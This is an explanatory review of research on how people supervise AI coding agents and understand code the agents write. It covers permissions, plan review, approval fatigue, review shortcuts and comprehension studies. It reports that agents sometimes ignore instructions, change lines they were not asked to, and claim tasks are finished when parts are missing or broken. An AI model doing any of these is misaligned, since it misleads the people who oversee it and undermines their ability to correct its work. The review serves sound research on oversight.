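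The more often a test would fail on wrong code, the more a pass should reassure the researcher. As a made-up example, suppose 10% of scripts like hers contain a mistake and correct scripts always pass. If independent tests catch 80% of the mistakes, a script that passes them has about a 2% chance of being wrong. If the model's own tests catch only 20%, because they usually repeat its mistakes, that chance is about 8%. Neither Fakhoury and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues measured how often a model's tests repeat its mistakes.

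The underscore example shows what can go wrong when nobody reviews the tests. Program A is wrong but passes all three of the model's tests, while the correct program fails two. Before the user has answered anything, TiCoder ranks A first. In the experiment, both tests for this function stated the wrong output. Everyone who judged the tests rejected them, but software that ran them automatically would have rejected the correct program.

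When a model writes both the code and the tests, agreement between them can't show that the model understood what the researcher wanted. Fakhoury and colleagues argue that an earlier method, CodeT, has this weakness. It generates programs and tests with a model, then favors those that agree with each other most. In their view, a user has no more reason to trust the result than to trust the model's code directly. That goes a little too far, since they also say that this kind of ranking improves accuracy on standard problems.

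Asking the user doesn't fully solve the problem either, because TiCoder prioritizes tests on which its programs disagree. If every program duplicates patients who changed clinics, a test of that case scores 0 because it can't distinguish between the programs. The test then goes to the bottom of the list, and the user may never see it.

The researcher can avoid this by choosing the example herself. One person in O'Brien and colleagues' survey made two small data files whose right answer was easy to work out, and ran the generated code on them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that tools could offer such examples by default and display the results. For the join, she needs only three patients, one of whom changed clinics, and an expected output of three rows. To write down that output, she also has to decide which of the two clinics the patient who moved belongs to, which she hadn't specified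 in her request to the assistant.

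## Supervising coding agents: plans, approvals and review

The researcher with the blood-pressure data could ask a coding agent to attach each patient's clinic to the symptom scores, rerun the analysis and update the results table. She would do little of the work herself but would have four chances to control it.

| Control point | What she sees | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and permissions | A file of project rules, and settings for what the agent may do | She forgets a rule, or the agent doesn't follow it |
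| Plan | A list of steps, before the work starts | The agent departs from the plan |
| Single actions | A request to run a command or open a file | She approves it without reading it |
| Finished change | A diff, a summary and test results | The diff is too long to read, or the tests miss the mistake |

### Instructions and permissions

Many projects contain a text file that the agent reads at the start of every session. She might write in hers that ten patients changed clinics, that the analysis should use the clinic from their first visit, and that the agent must not alter the raw readings. She can also set permissions, which determine what the agent can do without asking, what needs her approval and what the software blocks.

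Models don't always follow instructions. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly, and one said that the agent sometimes did as instructed and sometimes went off "on a tangent". A read-only setting on the raw file works even when the model doesn't follow instructions, so the researcher should protect her readings that way. No setting can enforce the rule about first visits, so it has to go in the instructions.

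All 17 developers saw a need to limit their agents. Some spent a lot of time setting limits, and one kept a list of things the agent may never delete. Others used the default settings and mostly put their rules in individual prompts instead of a standing file, so they had to remember each rule for every task.

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents how much freedom they gave an agent in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the ratings, differences between kinds of work explained only 2%, and the other 70% fit neither pattern. People were a little more cautious where mistakes are dangerous, with 39% giving the agent a lot of freedom in security work, compared with 51% in documentation. The ratings may differ so little between kinds of work partly because many agents apply one permission setting to a whole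 session or project. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions together, since personal habit seems to have so much influence.

### The plan

For the clinic job, the agent might propose to match the two tables by patient number, keep the clinic from each patient's first visit, confirm that 100 rows remain, and rerun the analysis. The researcher can read this plan in a minute and correct it before the agent starts. Like co-planning in research documents, this review is meant to save more work than it takes.

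The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study put a lot of effort into this stage. They split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately, and some wrote the most important lines of code themselves to show the agent what they meant. They found it hard to judge how much detail an agent needs. One gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent would add T to the route, but a programmer would realize that the code also needs a setting for how long the stop lasts.

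Several developers then took the plan as a reliable account of what the agent did. One looked only at the plan and the result, saying, "I don't care what it does in between." This saves a lot of reading, but the agent may run into something the plan doesn't cover. If the clinic table has no visit dates, the agent can't tell which clinic came first, so it might keep whichever is listed first in the file, count 100 rows and carry on. The code would then no longer follow the plan, even though the plan was still right.

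### Approving single actions

While working, the agent may stop and ask to run a command, install a package or open a file. The researcher sees the command and allows or refuses it, but she often can't tell much from it about what will happen. For example, a request to run the cleaning script looks the same whether the script saves a new file or overwrites the raw readings.

If the agent asks about everything, she'll probably start approving requests without reading them. If it asks about very little, it may do something harmful without her knowledge. The share of harmful actions she stops is

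c × r,

where c is the share that trigger a request and r is the chance that she reads such a request closely enough to see the harm. The numbers below are made up, for a job with 60 actions.

| Setting | Requests | c | r | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 60 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Ask about risky kinds of action | 5 | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Ask about nothing | 0 | 0% | – | 0% |

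Asking only about risky actions does best in the table because of the assumption that her attention drops steeply as requests increase. If she still read half of 60 requests carefully, asking about everything would do almost as well. Studies show that people pay less attention to security warnings they see repeatedly, but Wu and colleagues list the same effect for coding agents as a hypothesis to test.

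Of the 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. The share for a single type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. People who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to do this as the rest (61% compared with 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). Yet requiring approval or a warning before risky actions was the most common safeguard, used by 63%.

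Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps the better-informed developers watch the agent instead of reading its requests, but the survey can't show this. The answers are also self-reported, and quick approval is reasonable for a familiar, harmless command.

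Making mistakes reversible avoids some of this trade-off. If the researcher keeps a copy of the raw readings outside the agent's reach, she can restore an overwritten file in a minute, whether or not she read the request. This reduces L, the loss from missing an error, in the inequality for whether a check is worthwhile. But some actions can't be reversed, such as leaking a password. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from customers' software appeared to be irreversible. If these actions were spread evenly across jobs, a job with 60 actions would include at least one about 38% of the time (1 − 0.992⁶⁰). They probably cluster in certain jobs, such as those that send emails, and those are the jobs where a request is worth reading.

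### Watching and interrupting

Anthropic makes the coding agent Claude Code and can see how people supervise it. By default, the agent asks before each action, but users can set it to approve all actions automatically. They can also interrupt it during a turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with everything approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
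| Turns interrupted by the user | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That's plausible, but the figures on automatic approval compare different people as well as different amounts of experience. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions, where the share passes 40%, had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

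An interruption also shows only that the user noticed something. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons Anthropic lists. Claude itself sorted the reasons, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions to check. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 34% of developers said they had stepped in because of a risky command, compared with 65% who had because the agent misunderstood the task.

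The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The researcher would want it to stop and ask if it found that the clinic table has no dates. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

How closely people watch their agents is unclear. Most of the 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work, and looked for signs such as an unusually long run. A year later, 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they monitored the output and intervened when necessary. The 17 developers had mostly given their agents small tasks, which may explain the difference.

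Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, saw both habits when they observed 19 experienced developers working with agents on their own projects. The developers also drew diagrams of how they supervise. One developer read the agent's messages for a while, did something else, and came back to stop it if something seemed badly wrong. Another did other work or watched YouTube. Park and colleagues therefore treat waiting as a separate stage from monitoring.

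Their framework adapts Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, in which the supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns. With a coding agent, the written plan already serves as the instructions, so teaching comes later, when the developer explains what to correct. The framework has seven stages:

- Plan: set the goal and limits, and revise the plan until it fits.
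- Monitor: follow the agent's work.
- Wait: do something else while it runs.
- Review: compare the result with what was intended.
- Teach: tell the agent what to change, then monitor and review again.
- Manual Fix: make the correction by hand, then review again.
- Update Assets: add what was learned to the project's standing instructions.

One task can therefore pass through the same control point several times. If the researcher finds the mistake with the clinics, she can tell the agent to use the appointment records and then review the new version herself. She can also add the rule to her instruction file so that the next task starts with it.

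Park and colleagues also studied 102 Reddit threads about coding agents, chosen because they contained many remarks on supervision. In the 30 threads they coded first, 366 of 1,114 excerpts were about reviewing and 73 about monitoring. These counts don't measure time spent, because people post about whatever bothers them, but they fit the impression from the interviews that most checking happens after the agent has finished.

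### Reviewing the finished change

When the agent finishes, the researcher sees a diff of the files, a summary and the test results, and can review them carefully. One developer studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues read and approved every line because coworkers would ask how the code worked. Others reviewed code strictly when it had to fit into a large existing system but were more relaxed about prototypes.

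Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that developers used at this point. All of them could miss the mistake in the clinic job.

| Shortcut | What happens in the clinic job |
|---|---|
| Take the plan as a record of the work | The plan says "first visit", but the code uses the first row |
| Take passing tests as proof | The test expects 100 rows, and there are 100 |
| Skim the code and summary for anything odd | The line looks like any other join |
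| Trust the agent in unfamiliar territory | She doesn't know that this command keeps rows in file order |

One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code if the tests captured everything the users wanted. That's true, but writing such tests requires the same understanding as checking the code. Another developer gave two agents the same request and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement is good evidence when the agents make different mistakes, but both might make the same one, such as assuming that the first row is the first visit.

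Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations, because agents produce more than anyone can read. That may be right, but interviews can't show how often a shortcut let a mistake through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2025.

Wu and colleagues' newer survey suggests that review still isn't easy. Of the respondents, 55% found large changes across several files hard to review, 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible code, and 41% said agents often claimed to be finished when parts were missing or broken. Half sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. An agent asked to fix one line may also change others, so several of the interviewed developers felt they had to review everything again after each correction.

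### When changes arrive faster than people can review them

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging adds it to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

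They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and corrected for changes among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if one developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 18 while those colleagues go from 10 to 12, AI is estimated to have multiplied the developer's output by 1.8/1.2, or 1.5. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect everyone, but it can't remove every bias, because developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, and early adopters were already unusually productive.

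Output per person had nearly doubled by April 2026, ten months after the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing with use, reaching about 1.5 times its original level under strict controls for calendar month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The additional pull requests were larger than earlier ones, so people hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces.

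Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and within months automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. If a reviewer who used to spend two hours a day on six pull requests now reviews twelve in the same time, each gets ten minutes instead of twenty. If each is also a quarter longer, the time per line falls by 60%.

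The rates at which developers reverted changes or fixed them after merging stayed flat, which is good news because hasty review could have let in many more bugs. But if 2% of pull requests are reverted, going from 1,000 to 2,000 pull requests still raises the number of reverts from 20 to 40. Developers also have to notice a problem before they can revert it, and they are less likely to notice a silent defect. Output was highest in the last month of the study, so defects from that month had little time to surface. The flat rates are consistent with automated review making up for hurried people, but also with extra errors that hadn't been found yet.

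He and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound, not a typical case, because the company paid for AI tools without usage limits and encouraged experiments. They also counted pull requests, which may not reflect the value of the work.

The findings contrast with a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. Wu and colleagues recount that experienced open-source developers in the trial took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI but believed it had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it does not measure current agents. It also timed tasks instead of counting pull requests, and a person can submit more pull requests without finishing each one sooner.

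The gap between how fast developers felt and how fast they were is still a reason to be cautious about surveys. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities, such as tracking changes across files, very or extremely demanding. Supervising may be less work than programming and still be tiring. But these self-reports can't establish how much time anyone saved.

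### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Laws and company policies often require a human in the loop, a person who monitors an automated system and can step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents, as companies now build and use them, make people worse at this job. Agents produce more reasoning, commands and output than anyone can follow, and they ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention. People who delegate the work also lose the practice they need to recognize mistakes, as Bainbridge warned. Since companies often train models on human feedback, careless supervision could also affect later models.

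Mitchell and colleagues want agent developers to add pauses at important moments and displays that help people catch up with what the agent is doing. They want employers to train people to notice fatigue, rotate supervision among them, and make sure they keep practicing the underlying work. These ideas seem sensible, particularly since Anthropic says Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool.

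But their position paper contains no new measurements. Much of its evidence that skills decline comes from kinds of automation and AI use other than coding agents. For coding agents, it relies partly on Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, which Passi also worked on, so the two papers aren't independent.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* by Awan (2026) tested a related worry, that developers become complacent and put in less effort. It again used difference-in-differences, comparing 669 developers in 103 software projects before and after agents arrived with 228 developers in projects without agent activity.

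| | After agents arrived | Also in projects without agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding effort | Stable | – |
| Testing | Slightly better on all three measures | No |
| Descriptions of pull requests | 76.8% longer | No |
| Reviews | Faster, less detailed, more permissive | Yes |

Awan found no sign that agents had reduced developers' effort. Reviews became more superficial, but this happened in the comparison group too, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in how people develop software. Without that group, researchers would probably have attributed it to the agents.

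The result doesn't fully rule out agents as a cause, though. Developers in the comparison projects may have used AI in ways that left no detectable agent activity, and the wider changes may also be related to AI. The longer descriptions are weak evidence of effort, since an agent can write a long description in seconds. At the company He and colleagues studied, the terse approvals may also partly reflect a general trend, but it is harder to explain twice as many pull requests per reviewer that way.

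Awan measured what developers did, while Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with how well developers can judge an agent's work. A developer could write as much code and as many tests as before and still catch fewer of the agent's mistakes. In the silent-defect experiment, most people who missed an error had done some extra checking. A proper test of the out-of-the-loop argument would plant defects in agents' work and measure whether the same people find fewer of them after a year of supervising agents. The evidence so far gives more reason to worry about developers' attention to approval requests than to believe they have stopped making an effort.

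### Showing evidence that fits the task

In *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose giving people something easier to check than a diff. For a web page, the agent could show a preview. For a data-processing script, it could summarize the main steps, including how it handled missing values. They also note that agents' changes tend to be longer than the reference solutions to the same programming problems, which makes a plain diff slow to read.

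Tests are the usual alternative, but Wang and colleagues warn that tests a model writes for its own code aren't independent evidence. They still consider tests valuable when someone states a requirement once and can then reuse the test.

For the clinic job, the agent could list the ten patients who moved, showing each patient's two clinics, which one it kept and the visit date it relied on. The date column would be empty, so the researcher would see the problem at once. A written summary saying that the code "keeps each patient's first clinic" would hide the problem.

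Wang and colleagues suggest measuring a display by how often people using it correctly judge whether the output is right. If they judge 85 of 100 results correctly, the display scores 0.85. But if 90 of the 100 results are right, someone who approves everything without looking scores 0.90, so it would be better to report overreliance (accepting wrong results) and underreliance (rejecting right ones) separately.

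They haven't tested these displays with users, but developers seem to want something similar. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, 35% of the 175 answers mentioned being able to see what the agent does and why. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents preview which files an action will change before asking for approval. Such a preview would help the researcher notice that her cleaning script is about to overwrite the raw readings.

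### An operator who could not read the code

Some people who supervise coding agents can't review code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman without software training who used agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handled scheduling and payroll and helped with notes. The study draws on two interviews with her and six months of project records.

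She delegated the programming and most of the technical review, but approved the approach to each feature before the agent started. A separate agent, which hadn't seen the conversation with the first one, reviewed the code. She then tried the feature in a private copy of the platform, and nothing reached the live version without her approval. File permissions and the design of the system prevented the agents from accessing the live data. For hard decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question and compared their answers.

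She also didn't trust a test just because it passed. She had the failures it was supposed to catch recreated, to see whether the test would fail. This check suits people who can't read the code, because it needs only a known fault and a visible result.

The private copy worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved properly. Most of the trouble came from things she could know about only through other software:

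- Some backup monitors confirmed that steps in the process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- One audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result.
- One monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly "repaired" it, which disrupted the platform.

A report can easily overstate the pass rate by leaving out checks that never ran. If 88 of 100 checks pass, two fail and ten never run, counting only completed checks gives 88/90, or 98%. An agent's summary of its own tests can mislead a researcher in the same way.

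Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with four outside references, including lists of common security weaknesses. The checks covered 69 of 84 items (82%). That's impressive for someone without training, but it doesn't show that the platform was secure, because a check can cover an item and still miss the problem. The lists are also public, so the models may have learned them in training.

This is one case, and Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the operator's involvement may have made the account too favorable. They didn't establish that her methods reduced defects or that the platform met the legal requirements for health data. The agents that reviewed the code came from the same model family as the one that wrote it, so they may have overlooked the same problems.

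Her experience is still useful to people who can read code but have more of it than they can review. They can ask whether a monitor, test or reviewing agent ran, and whether it checked the result they care about or only an intermediate step. Checking the result of a backup means restoring it to a spare machine and opening the files.

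## What programmers understand of code an agent wrote

The operator who built a healthcare platform without reading its code depended on agents for every repair. A researcher who can program is in much the same position if she doesn't understand a script an agent wrote for her. Suppose the script adds each patient's first clinic to her blood-pressure data, and a month later a reviewer asks her to use the most recent clinic instead. If she knows which line selects the clinic, she can change it herself, or ask the agent to change it and check the result. Otherwise she can only pass the request to the agent, and she has little basis for accepting or rejecting what it returns.

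Understanding her own program is different from learning a skill she can use elsewhere, and researchers have tested the two separately. She might know exactly what her script does with patients who changed clinics but still need help to write a join. Even if she is good at joins, she might not know what this script does because she never read it.

### Students who built a game

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer-science students build a web page for "zic-zac-zoe", a variant of tic-tac-toe. Players place two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board, and the first to fill a row or column wins. The students had up to 50 minutes, and nobody told them they would later be asked about their code.

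Half of the participants used a coding agent that edited their files, showed each change as a diff and summarized what it had done. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of at most five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

Agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered 12 questions that another model had tailored to their own program, and could see only the code snippets in the questions. The last column of the table gives Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

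| What the student had to do | Agent | Chatbot | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out names that appear in their code | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Tell their own snippet from an equivalent one | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Say what a piece of their code is for | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Predict what a change to their code would do | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Over all the questions, agent users did much worse (d above 0.80, p < 0.002). When asked to pick out their own code from two snippets, they did barely better than chance (50%). But this is the least useful ability in the table. People remember lines they have typed, and both snippets did the same thing.

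The groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is closer to what the researcher needs when a reviewer writes. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the page behaved but not the code behind it. Scores were around 75%, so easy questions can't be the whole explanation. The gap between the groups in explaining what code is for is more worrying, because someone who doesn't know what a function does can't tell whether the agent has changed the right one.

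Two smaller studies of GitHub Copilot, another programming assistant, also found that people can produce working code without understanding it. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), participants using Copilot did better on tasks in an existing codebase, but their comprehension didn't improve. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes ten experienced developers. One couldn't explain a solution that passed 112 of 136 tests, while another gave a good explanation of one that passed only 31. The other eight showed no such mismatch between test results and understanding.

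### Why the agent users' lead reversed

In the last part of Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students had 20 minutes to extend their own page. They had to let players win by holding all four corners, color the symbols and add a reset button. This time, all the students could use the chatbot but not the agent.

Agent users scored about 4 percentage points higher on average, but the 95% interval runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to split this small difference into three parts:

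| Source of the difference | Effect on agent users' score |
|---|---|
| They started from a more complete page | +18 points |
| They understood their code less well | −20 points |
| Everything else | +6 points (could be chance) |

Agent users had a head start because a working page is easier to extend than a broken one, but their weaker understanding offset it. Controlling for initial accuracy means comparing students whose first pages were equally good. This removes the head start and reverses the agent users' advantage, leaving them roughly 14 points behind.

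The reversal is suggestive, but differences in programming skill and familiarity with the chatbot could explain part of it. Students needed to program well to produce a good first page with the chatbot but not with the agent, so among students with equally good pages, the chatbot users were probably better programmers to begin with. Balepur and colleagues adjusted for scores on a 12-question background quiz, which can't capture all of that difference. The agent users also had only five minutes to get used to the chatbot, which the others already knew.

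### Pasted prompts and automatic acceptance

Twenty-five of the 27 students who used an agent copied requirements from the task description into their prompts at least once, and about 79% of all prompts were such copies. These 25 students averaged 65% on the comprehension questions. The nine students who sometimes translated a requirement into technical terms, such as where an element should go on the page, averaged 74%.

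Students who reviewed the agent's edits more carefully also tended to understand the code better. If a student sent another prompt without dealing with the last edit, the system accepted the edit automatically. The six students who let this happen averaged 62% on comprehension, compared with 78% for the seven who accepted changes file by file. Those seven had also scored higher on the background quiz, 71% against 60%. More careful reviewing was still associated with better comprehension after adjusting for background, but the groups are tiny and overlap, because one student could be counted in more than one. Even the file-by-file reviewers understood less than the average chatbot user.

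Students recognized that they understood less with the agent, but they still preferred it. Chatbot users rated using an agent for new tasks 3.9 out of 5, the chatbot they had used 2.7, and being able to switch between the two 4.1. One agent user said, "I didn't have to think at all." Another rarely reviewed the agent's changes, despite expecting this to be harmful in the long run. A tool that protects understanding by making people do more of the work may therefore attract few users.

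### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people pick up a transferable skill while working with an assistant. Their 52 participants were mostly professional or freelance programmers, and none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes for two short tasks using Trio. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write the whole solution on request.

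They then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or 15 percentage points, but also gives it as 17%. Either way, the gap is sizeable (d = 0.74, p = 0.01). The groups differed most on debugging questions, which test the skill a person needs most when an assistant's code is wrong.

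People with the assistant weren't clearly faster (p = 0.39), but all of them finished, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. Several people with the assistant spent a long time on their questions to it, up to 11 minutes in total. The median number of errors was one with the assistant and three without it, and many of the extra errors involved the ideas the quiz tested. Shen and Tamkin think resolving these errors taught people to debug, which is plausible.

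They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the assistant's users into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
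| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people in the last three rows scored about as well as those who worked without AI, or better. But this part of the study is observational, since nobody assigned people to the patterns. People who ask about concepts may learn more because they ask, or they may be people who understand such libraries easily. People who keep asking the assistant to fix errors may simply be struggling. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish a causal link, and the best row has only two people, which is very little evidence for one.

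A review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), makes the same point about trials in this field generally. Researchers randomly assigned people an interface or a type of feedback, but not a way of thinking, so the trials can't show directly that thinking harder preserved learning.

In Shen and Tamkin's data, people who retyped the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but their quiz scores were not notably different. Making people retype code isn't enough if they don't think about it.

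### Designs that support understanding

Explanations, the most obvious remedy, were not enough in Balepur and colleagues' study, where the agent summarized every edit beside a diff and its users still understood less. The six students who asked it to explain the code averaged 64%, slightly below even those who copied the requirements. (The paper's text says the copiers scored lowest, but its figures show otherwise.) Those six may have asked because they were lost. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who asked for explanations did well. These groups are small and their results conflict, so they don't settle whether explanations help.

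An explanation may work better if it shows how the parts of a program fit together. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) mentions a 16-person study of an interface that draws an agent's project as a graph. The interface directed developers' understanding towards the relationships between components, but that doesn't necessarily mean they understood the project better.

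A tool can also prompt the programmer to explain the code. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested this with 78 novices who built a course-enrollment app. One group worked by hand, one had unrestricted help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one had the same help but had to explain each substantial piece of generated code before the editor would apply it. A second model graded the explanations. If an explanation only restated the code, the programmer got guiding questions and had to try again. Programmers in this group needed 2.4 attempts on average.

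Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI, planted a bug in everyone's app and gave them 30 minutes to repair it.

| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with required explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the first version | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Minutes spent building it | 88 | 48 | 65 |
| Repaired the bug | 69% | 23% | 62% |

The explanations seem to have nearly tripled the share of people who could repair their own app, and they took about 16 extra minutes. That would be well worth the time, but the test favored the design. The tool always asked how the code handled "state updates" (how the app keeps track of what has changed), and the planted bug was a fault in those updates. The app showed a course as added before the database had confirmed it. Of those who repaired the bug after giving explanations, 64% said they knew where to look only because they had been required to explain. They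 may have understood their code better, or they may have learned from the question which part of it mattered. A second trial should plant a bug unrelated to the question.

The people who worked by hand had also met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out, so they had less code to search. Of those who had to give explanations, 72% at first found having to do so annoying or an obstacle.

*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) reports weaker results for similar ideas. With Lead-and-Reveal, learners work out what each step should do before they see its code. They took 1.82 times as long as with ordinary generated code and showed no statistically significant improvement in performance, but they judged their own ability more accurately. Trace-and-Predict, in which learners follow the code and predict what it will do, took 2.66 times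 as long and hindered them more.

Simpler code is an appealing alternative because it needs no extra effort from the user. In Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users whose programs were shorter and had proportionally fewer comments understood them better, but nobody has tested whether making an agent write shorter code would improve understanding. Agents' code is already simple in one sense. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) examined 5,027 Python files that agents had changed and found that over 90% of the language features in them were basic, much as in human-written code. The researcher's faulty join would count as easy code by that standard, and it is hard to understand only because the reader has to know that some patients have two clinics.

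The remaining option is to leave some of the work to the user. The restricted chatbot was an extreme version of this, and it preserved understanding but left the first page less complete. Tools could let people write the important parts and hand over the rest, which fits the students' wish to switch, but nobody has tested whether they would switch at the right moments. The idea has some support outside programming. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practiced empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. Claude Code and ChatGPT have modes meant to teach as they help, but Shen and Tamkin didn't test them.

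### How much understanding is enough

Many programmers would reply that nobody needs to understand every line. They already rely on libraries they have never read and on colleagues' code they know only by what it does. On this view, a programmer who insists on understanding everything an agent writes loses most of the time the agent saves.

Oertel and colleagues' own experiment gives this reply some support. Each of their 35 participants (students, academics and professional developers) wrote one short Java function by hand and another with a chat assistant. For a third task, they only read the description, and the experimenters supplied a ready-made function afterwards. The experimenters planted four or five errors in each of the three functions and asked participants to find them.

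| | Written by hand | Written with the assistant | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write (min:s) | 24:41 | 14:31 | – |
| Time spent looking for errors (min:s) | 2:03 | 2:33 | 4:08 |
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |

Using the assistant saved ten minutes per function but added half a minute of work later. It also left people less able to find errors, though they still did much better than with unfamiliar code. If one function in ten contained a single error like these, with or without the assistant, people who used it would miss one extra error in roughly 120 functions and save about 19 hours. That seems worthwhile for small functions, unless the error ends up in a published paper.

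Three participants saw little difference on such small tasks but expected a bigger one on larger tasks. Accepting less understanding of the code can also mean putting work off. One participant described checking the generated code as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

The comparison with libraries is also weaker than it sounds, because a popular library has maintainers, documentation and thousands of users who will notice when it breaks, while the researcher is the only user of her script. If the script mishandles ten patients' data and she doesn't know how it processes them, nobody else is likely to find out.

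*Epistemological Debt* (2026) distinguishes measures that build understanding from those that only limit the damage when understanding is missing. For example, a newcomer to a project can build understanding by working things out by hand before generating code. To limit damage, a programmer can treat generated code as an untrusted outside component and test it on many automatically generated inputs to see whether a stated rule ever fails. The researcher could require that the number of patients never changes, whatever tables go in. She could then leave the join unread, but she would have to understand the data well enough to know that the rule should hold. The paper proposes this framework without testing it.

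The experiments don't show how much understanding is enough. In all four main studies, people did the follow-up task without the tool that had written their code. That is a fair way to measure what they know, but in practice they usually still have the agent. Nobody compared how well people with good and poor understanding direct an agent through a correction, as the researcher must when the reviewer writes. Poor understanding might matter less then, because the agent can find the right line, or more, because she has to judge another change she doesn't understand.

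Each experiment also took place in a single session. Of the errors that participants in Oertel and colleagues' study found in their handwritten code, they said they caught 59% because they remembered the original, compared with 34% of those they found in the assisted code. Such memories fade, so the advantage of writing by hand may shrink over a few months. In a large project, gaps in understanding might instead accumulate.

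Many participants were students or novices, and all the assistants ran on models much weaker than today's. Better models make fewer mistakes, so people need to step in less often. But Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant they studied did, because people can use agents with even less thought.

Until someone runs the missing comparison, it seems sensible for the researcher to understand the decisions in her script and leave the wording to the agent. She should know what a row stands for before and after the join, which clinic the script keeps for a patient who moved, and which patients it drops. She can test herself by predicting how one small change would affect the results table, then making that change in a copy of the script and running the copy.
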